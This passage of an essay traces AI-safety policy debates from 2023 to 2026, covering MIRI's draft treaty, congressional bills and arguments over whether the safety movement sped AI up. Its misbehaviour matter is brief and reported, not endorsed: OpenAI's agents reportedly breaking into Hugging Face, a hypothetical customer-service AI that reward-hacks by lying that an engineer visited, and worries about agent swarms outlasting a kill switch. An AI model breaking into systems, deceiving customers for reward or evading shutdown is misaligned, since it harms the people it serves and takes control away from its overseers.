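or about five years. Someone hiding a cluster just under the limit would therefore get nowhere quickly. Ten hidden clusters that worked together perfectly could do it in six months, so inspectors would have to look for networks of small clusters too.

Better training methods would weaken a fixed limit on computing power. If researchers learned to train models three times as efficiently each year, then after three years a legal training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what 2.7 × 10^25 achieves today, which is more than it took to train GPT-4. This is why Yudkowsky wanted the ceiling to fall over time and why the draft also bans research towards superintelligence. But the research ban would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can tell what a mathematician is working on. The team conceded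 that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective, and that the political will for it didn't yet exist.

A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the agreement, and a technical body would carry out inspections. Coalition members could also act against any outside country that was trying to build superintelligence. This keeps the most controversial part of Yudkowsky's essay but changes who would be likely to be attacked. His critics had imagined America bombing Chinese data centres, whereas in the draft China is one of the enforcers. This greatly reduces the risk of a war between nuclear powers, but it makes the whole plan depend on China's agreement.

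### How would it end?

MIRI doesn't want the halt to be permanent. Duleba wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic. Bourgon wanted to resume once people understood the technology far better and could keep it out of careless or malicious hands, though he recognised that regulators might struggle to tell when that point had come. Soares and Yudkowsky both thought that humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of ability. Soares had suggested making people more intelligent, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and letting them work on alignment.

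Readers of the 2024 strategy had doubts about this exit. One thought copying minds was many decades away and breeding more intelligent people would take a century or two. Another feared that even the kindest person, given enormous power and millions of subjective years to use it, might destroy everyone by accident. Somebody replied that vastly more capable people would also be much better at avoiding mistakes, and that if even they couldn't be trusted, a pause would only postpone the disaster. That reply is a challenge to anyone who wants a temporary halt, because a halt helps only if somebody can use the time to make the next attempt safer.

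Dai's other complaint, that MIRI's case relies too heavily on misalignment, applies more to the book than to the treaty. A well-aligned AI could still let a dictator take permanent control or help someone build weapons, and MIRI's technical governance team cites misuse and conflict between states as further reasons for its draft treaty. The book's title omits those reasons and gives the public a single claim to judge, which is false if anybody builds a superintelligence and people survive.

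### Six members in one room

By late summer of 2026 the idea of a ban had reached legislatures. At the start of September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to outlaw superintelligence. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that most of Congress was paying little attention to AI at the time. Lawmakers in Britain were attempting something similar to the bill, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). MIRI may have helped bring the idea to Congress. The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the book by MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares convinced Casar of the danger. Mowshowitz admires Yudkowsky and offers this as proof that Yudkowsky's methods work.

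On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts spread far beyond the industry, and colleagues said they shared his fear. Evan Hubinger, an alignment scientist who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

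Congress had already heard that summer about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* then reported that dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting plans to regulate AI. Soares, who used to struggle for their attention, went to Washington to meet one representative. In an interview that thezvi quotes, he said the group left the door open and about six members came in, "frantically asking a bunch of questions" such as how much time they had and what they should do. He thought it was the first time they had asked.

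A policy adviser told the Hindustan Times that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. Yudkowsky had been giving the same warning for more than twenty years, but Coxon had built the systems. Coxon's case supports the argument, made on LessWrong in 2023, that worried people give up credibility when they refuse to work at AI companies. It also supports those who wanted worried employees to leave, because Coxon got a hearing by resigning.

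Coxon's proposal differed from MIRI's. According to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*, he said on television that Sunday that Congress should let the laboratories regulate themselves for now while it worked out a longer-term plan, because he believed their leaders sincerely wanted to slow down. He also doubted that a "kill switch" for rogue AI would work for long, since a swarm of agents might already have spread across the internet. MIRI's off-switch is meant to stop development before that point, but it too depends on governments acting in time.

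Congress did not treat MIRI as its main adviser. Sanders invited Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra to brief senators privately on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). The witnesses at a Senate hearing two weeks later included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. He testified that he saw about an even chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). According to an observer whom Mowshowitz quotes, one senator asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI to improve itself. Another worried that China had no concern for human life.

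The bill that Sanders unveiled later that month has two main parts, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in other advanced development until federal safety rules exist, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and that offenders could face up to twenty years in prison. The threshold is ten times MIRI's ceiling, and the bill would bind only developers subject to American law.

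Other proposals were milder. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill that existed largely because of Coxon's resignation, according to sources cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed Congress taking the lead, calling it "obviously less qualified" than the industry to write the rules, as Common Dreams reported in *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Trump dismissed the alarm as a hoax and said any slowdown would only benefit China. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Chinese state media accused him of Cold War tactics, according to the Cyprus Mail. This is a bad sign for a treaty that both countries would have to lead.

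The public's views were closer to MIRI's than either government's were. In one poll that Mowshowitz cites, nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, and in another 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But even after a sharp rise, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, so politicians could safely ignore the majority's view on it.

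In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On 1 December Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Amodei had proposed a law to slow advanced AI, and that safety experts thought it would still permit dangerous progress. A day later the same outlet's *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that Amodei had announced a halt to Anthropic's most advanced models. This second claim fits poorly with the first report and needs confirmation. Sanders told the Senate that day that AI threatened the existence of the human race. His bill was still in committee, and he planned to reintroduce it in January, when the Democrats would control the agenda but Trump could still veto whatever Congress passed.

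## The argument over whether the whole effort did more harm than good, 2023–2026

MIRI's campaign for a halt depends on convincing more people that AI could kill everyone, which Yudkowsky had already spent twenty years trying to do. Anyone deciding whether to support the campaign has a reason to ask what his earlier effort achieved. Most of the earlier disputes were about a single launch, grant or training method. When Habryka closed his offices in 2023, he asked whether the whole effort had done more harm than good, and the question came up again in 2026 when a funder appealed for recruits.

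### The appeal

In March 2026 Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, published *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Capacity-building means finding people who might work on catastrophic risks, training them and introducing them to each other. Her team gave more than $150 million to this work in 2025. She thought many of the people safety groups were hiring for research or policy would achieve more by starting organisations that bring in others.

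Bergal argues that if you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to devote a career to AI safety, you nearly double what you achieve in your lifetime. This only works if people can be persuaded, and she had survey evidence that they can. In 2023 her team asked 329 people who were doing useful work on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers most. Sixty percent put something her team funded among their top four influences. A quarter named a university group, 20% the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and 11% Yudkowsky's writing. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a survey of this kind to support its claim that the field wouldn't have grown nearly as much without such programmes.

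Bergal warned that the sample was haphazard, that some of it came from the organisations doing the recruiting, and that respondents might have thought of her grantees because her team was asking. The survey also measures only whether recruiting changed careers, not whether the changes did any good. Some respondents worked at AI labs, and Bergal's success stories include a researcher at Google DeepMind and another working on alignment at OpenAI. People who think the labs shouldn't exist may not count those as successes.

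In an appendix, she discussed how recruiters can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, or giving power to someone who makes everything worse. Her best guess was that groups working on catastrophic risks had been "very positive on net", even after subtracting the damage done by Sam Bankman-Fried. She had heard arguments against this, but said that answering them wasn't the point of her essay.

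### Costs and credits

One reader supplied the main argument she had left out. The reader wrote that, loosely speaking, efforts to build up the movement had produced DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if you count those companies, capacity-building "has probably been strongly net negative to date". The reader wasn't sure you should. An effective altruist had been harsher on the movement's own forum. That post said that if the movement's net impact was negative, the reason was its effect on AI timelines, and that members should be thinking hard about what had gone wrong.

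Habryka replied that the negative verdict was pretty plausible but not obvious, even counting the companies. He objected to counting the costs broadly and the benefits narrowly. If the movement is responsible for the labs, he argued, it is also responsible for its long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons and trying to solve the problem. It has also become one of the few places people turn to when working out what to do about AI. He thought this might be worth more than the harm from speeding up AI. In January 2023 he had said that he would feel better about a world without the three companies. That is compatible with his reply, since someone can regret the companies and still value the rest of what the movement produced.

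Bergal had heard versions of the reader's argument before and hadn't found them persuasive, for reasons close to Habryka's. Her intuition was that a world without the movement would be worse off. She doubted that AI would have been delayed long enough for society to use the time to prepare, and thought people would have faced the same dangers "more blindly". She also argued that the movement's past effects are a poor guide to the effects of new grants, because commercial investment in AI is now so large that a few more recruits can hardly speed it up, while safety groups still need people.

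Habryka's rule about counting both benefits and harms is fair, but some of the benefits are a response to the harm. People who understand AI risk are most useful when dangerous AI is close. If the movement helped bring it close, part of their work is repairing the movement's own damage. To answer this, Bergal has to argue that dangerous AI would have been almost as close without the movement, and she offers only an intuition to support that.

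The benefits are also hard to attribute. In *Best practices already exist*, the founder of a training programme called ML4Good reports that 39 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of control over AI by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number doubles about every five and a half months. That rate can't have held for the whole period, since even one member in early 2023 would have become well over a hundred. The founder also credits the existence of competent government agencies for AI largely to a decade of building up the field. That is probably true of the staff, many of whom came through the field's programmes. But ChatGPT would have alarmed some politicians anyway, and the movement can't take all the credit for their concern unless it also takes a good share of the blame for ChatGPT.

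A LessWrong writer argued that the rationalists had done a less visible good by tying AI safety to careful reasoning. Without Yudkowsky and the other early figures, the writer said, somebody would still have started an AI safety movement, but its members would have repeated whatever spread well, avoided conflict with their allies and panicked too much to think. Someone replied that subcultures commonly believe this sort of thing about themselves, so people should discount such claims about their own communities. An opponent of the labs thought the real movement was quite similar to the imagined one.

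### Where the recruits go

Another reader of Bergal's essay asked how many recruits end up making AI more powerful. The reply was a calculation with made-up numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a training programme sends 500 more to each, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. By that measure the programme has helped, even though half of its graduates went to work on capabilities.

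MATS, which pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors, surveyed its former participants and found that 49% were in alignment jobs or internships, another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. A later figure for capabilities work was higher, at one person in a capabilities job for every eight in safety. Someone from MATS thought this ratio was still far better than it needed to be, guessing that one new safety researcher makes up for about a hundred new capabilities researchers.

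The argument depends mostly on this guess, which is based on the assumption that the ratio is what matters. In the made-up example, the number of people working on capabilities also grows by 5%. If those additional people bring AGI nearer, safety researchers have less time, and a better ratio may not make up for that. A commenter also argued that techniques for making today's models behave can speed up capabilities without helping to control a much more intelligent system. If so, some of the people MATS counts on the safety side should be counted partly on the capabilities side, as Habryka had said of much alignment research in 2022.

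He no longer thought capacity-building should be judged as a whole. He thought some of it was predictably extremely good for the world and some predictably extremely bad, and that the bad undermined the good. Asked how to tell them apart, he said he had no one-sentence test. His best short version was to ask whether a programme mostly sends people to places where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or become more powerful themselves, or to places where their main job is to help others understand what is going on. Bergal also wanted people to judge programmes one at a time, and urged even sceptics to look for some worth doing. They seem to disagree mostly about how much of the current spending goes to worthwhile programmes.

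### Inspired by the warning

People outside the movement have been less willing to conclude that the effort did both good and harm. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accused those who predict extinction of doing their best to accelerate the industry they fear. The industrial analyst Ben Landau-Taylor made the most detailed version of this criticism in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in the magazine Palladium in January 2025. He had spent years around the rationalist community, so he was not a complete outsider.

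Landau-Taylor argued that anyone who convinces ambitious technologists that superintelligence is possible and supremely powerful will inspire some of them to build it. He thought this explained the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. The movement then gave the labs investors, a $30 million grant and staff. From 2015, he wrote, effective altruists invited the labs' leaders to speak and recruit at their conferences, with the full backing of the movement's leaders, and the policy became contentious only in 2022. He compared the result to the way environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power led to the building of coal plants.

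He also said that people had foreseen it. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI at the time, why raising awareness would help when it might inspire the very research they opposed. According to him, both already knew the argument and agreed that they might well make things worse, but neither explained why the benefits would be larger or seemed very interested. This is his own recollection of private conversations, but if it is accurate, it is more damaging than anything in the founders' emails, because it means that MIRI's leadership had considered the risk and gone ahead without weighing it. He admitted that he had pictured the danger wrongly. He had expected safety researchers to race against a foreign project, as in the Space Race, but instead American companies competed for profit.

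An employee who had been at MIRI for thirteen years disputed the charge in 2026, writing that MIRI hadn't brought AGI nearer on balance or, if it had, not by much. The employee called the story a myth that survives because it is funny and because Altman is good at spreading narratives that help him. Avoiding any message that might shorten timelines had been one of MIRI's top obsessions for more than twenty years, and was among the most annoying constraints on the employee's own writing. The employee also thought, with great uncertainty, that effective altruism had probably reduced the risk from AI overall, but called Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI a disaster.

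MIRI's caution is good evidence of what it intended, but weak evidence of what Altman or Musk took from the warnings. It is also compatible with Landau-Taylor's memory of 2013, since people can worry constantly about a side effect and never estimate its size. However, Landau-Taylor overstates the case when he says that Yudkowsky's arguments explicitly inspired OpenAI's team. Altman has said something similar about himself, but the 2015 emails are mainly about Google.

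Landau-Taylor expected the mistake to happen again in Washington. He predicted that officials who come to believe AI will decide the future of humanity will fund it for military purposes, as the United States has done with powerful technologies for a century, rather than regulate it to a halt. The same researchers, he thought, will do the work. The events of 2026 only partly support his prediction. Trump heard the warning and talked about beating China, but some lawmakers who heard it proposed banning superintelligence, which Landau-Taylor hadn't expected.

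### Inspired by the hype

Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), also argues that the doomers hurt their own cause, but he blames their exaggeration. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has long argued that large language models are unreliable and overrated. He shares the worry about safety and says that even ten or twenty years isn't much time to prepare, but he objects to people who said that AGI was only two or three years away. Because they were nominally independent of the companies, he argues, their fear worked as free publicity. He says it helped the companies get rich on promises they hadn't kept and drew attention from present harms such as cybercrime and fake pornography.

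Marcus thinks it also made governments greedy for the technology. His example is Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei wouldn't let the government use his company's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that act without a human in the loop, Hegseth turned to Altman, who signed what Marcus calls a weak contract full of loopholes. Marcus drew on an essay by Casey Mock, who argued that the doomers had assumed powerful people would respond sensibly to careful arguments, and hadn't considered what an impulsive official would do after hearing that AI was the turning point of history.

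Marcus and Landau-Taylor would therefore give different advice. Landau-Taylor's mechanism works just as well if the warning is true and calm, because a sober case for the power of superintelligence can still inspire an entrepreneur. Marcus blames false claims for the damage and thinks a realistic account of the technology would have avoided it. Their accounts also explain different periods. Nobody could have oversold language models to DeepMind's founders in 2010, so hype about those models can't explain how the company started. But after ChatGPT, investors could see a popular product and didn't need a philosophical argument to put money into AI.

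Marcus's version depends on how capable the systems are, and recent events count against it. In the summer of 2025 he struggled to find any domain in which language models truly acted without human intervention. A year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The people who said that AI would soon be dangerous were exaggerating less than he thought, though the break-in doesn't prove the shortest forecasts right and the models still make mistakes. The more accurate those people were, the less of the harm he can attribute to hype, and the more he would need an explanation like Landau-Taylor's.

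### A world without the warnings

Both critics assume that AI would have advanced more slowly if the doomers had kept quiet. The policy researcher David Manheim thought people who blame Yudkowsky also assume, without noticing, that somebody would have cared about safety without him. In *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, he imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction.

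That world has no DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers still discover that neural networks are good at recognising images, and engineers at Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies still develop language models, several years later than in reality. The companies sell these models as dull office software. Hardly anyone trains them on human preferences, because it is expensive and customers can add a list of banned words instead. When things go wrong, companies add dashboards. In one of his examples, a telephone company rewards its AI for closing complaints quickly, and the AI learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault.

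Then the big companies notice that larger models work much better. By early 2027 they are spending billions of dollars to train models on that year's chips, so they pass quickly through stages that took years in reality. The models end up running much of the economy while nobody checks what they are really doing. AI progress starts more slowly but then speeds up, reaching roughly the same point with fewer people who know what to worry about.

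Manheim says that none of this is evidence. He wanted to show that the usual alternative, in which everything happens later and more safely, is just as fictional. He succeeds, but some of his choices favour his conclusion. In his story, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines licenses its technology to Intel, Nvidia and other chip companies during the pandemic, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Without that deal, chips would be scarcer and the catching up would take longer. He also assumes that Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried. If the rationalists had stayed silent, Hinton might still have looked at a chatbot in, say, 2028 and raised the alarm, and he would have been at least as persuasive as they were.

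Others offer a simpler defense of the movement, which is that the labs would have come anyway. Google had the money and the researchers, and somebody would have built a rival. If so, as with RLHF, the movement is to blame only for how much sooner the labs appeared, and for whatever makes them worse than the labs that would have existed instead. It also deserves less credit, since somebody else might have founded the safety teams.

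### Adding it up

What these verdicts have in common fits in one line. Let *m* be the number of months by which the movement brought AGI nearer, *t* the amount that each of those months would have added to humanity's chance of survival, and *g* the amount that the movement added by having people ready. It did more good than harm if

*g* > *m* × *t*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is three percentage points and *t* is a tenth of a point. The movement did more good than harm if it brought AGI nearer by less than 30 months. If each month was worth three tenths of a point instead, the limit falls to 10 months. The limit is also 10 months if *t* stays at a tenth but others would have supplied most of the preparation, so that the movement can be credited with only one point. Small changes in these guesses, which nobody can check, could reverse the answer.

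Nobody has measured *m*. Christiano estimated the effect of his own early work on RLHF and language models at perhaps a few days, and a defender of Open Philanthropy's grant estimated the effect of the effective altruists at OpenAI at six months to three years. These estimates measure different things, and each is one person's judgement. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without these people, and those who know most about how the labs started have reputations or money at stake.

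People disagree even about whether *t* is above zero. Landau-Taylor thinks American institutions are getting worse, so a delay of five or ten years would leave a less competent government in charge. If he somehow became convinced that AGI was coming soon, he would want it sooner. On that assumption, he would have to count the labs that the doomers inspired as good for the world. His essay therefore shows that the movement failed by its own standards, but not that it did harm by his.

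Readers on LessWrong answered that most people who want more time want it for alignment research, and that technical knowledge accumulates even while governments decay. But one of them had come to doubt that even a hundred years of work would solve the technical problems, and now cared much more about making people more intelligent. For that purpose, a few extra months would have helped very little, though several decades might have helped a great deal. So *t* may not even be a fixed amount per month, and the line above is too simple.

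The answer also depends on what the movement is compared with. Bergal compares it with a world without the movement, and Manheim with a world that also lacks nearly everyone else who ever worried about AI. A third comparison is with the same movement behaving better, for instance by warning people about AI while refusing to fund or staff the companies building it. The movement could have been better than nothing and still have done a lot of avoidable damage. This third comparison is the most useful for somebody deciding what to do next, and it is the one critics inside the movement mostly have in mind.

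An alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 has given up on judging whether the effort did more harm than good overall. *What just happened?*, the researcher's 2026 history of the field, describes how much alignment researchers did to advance AI. The researcher remembers colleagues treating WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as a safety project because they thought a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers joined the project for that reason. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which a member of the team described as "WebGPT minus the Web".

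The author isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because judging that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences "which I can't do reliably". The author thinks nobody else in the field did it reliably either, since researchers can always imagine a future in which the work they want to do helps. People at the labs said that if they didn't build a system, somebody else would, but that was most likely to be another lab full of people who worried about AI and were saying the same thing. They also argued for using up the easy improvements early so that progress would be slower later. Different people applied this argument to methods, money and public understanding, until hardly anything was left to slow progress down.

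The author proposes judging people by whether they tend to bring about the opposite of what they say they want, a habit the author calls "pessimization". The author argues that such people shouldn't have great power, and neither should a community that lets them keep it. This test is easier than calculating humanity's chance of survival, since it requires knowing only someone's stated aim and the direction of their effect. It works well against anyone who promised to slow the race and then sped it up, but less well against Christiano, who wanted to make alignment research practical, partly succeeded, and never promised that AI wouldn't advance along the way.

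The author also applied the test to themselves. While writing the history, they reread an early LessWrong post about the community's reluctance to criticise the AI companies and found that they had given it the strongest downvote the site allows. They thought they had done so because they were afraid of alienating OpenAI.
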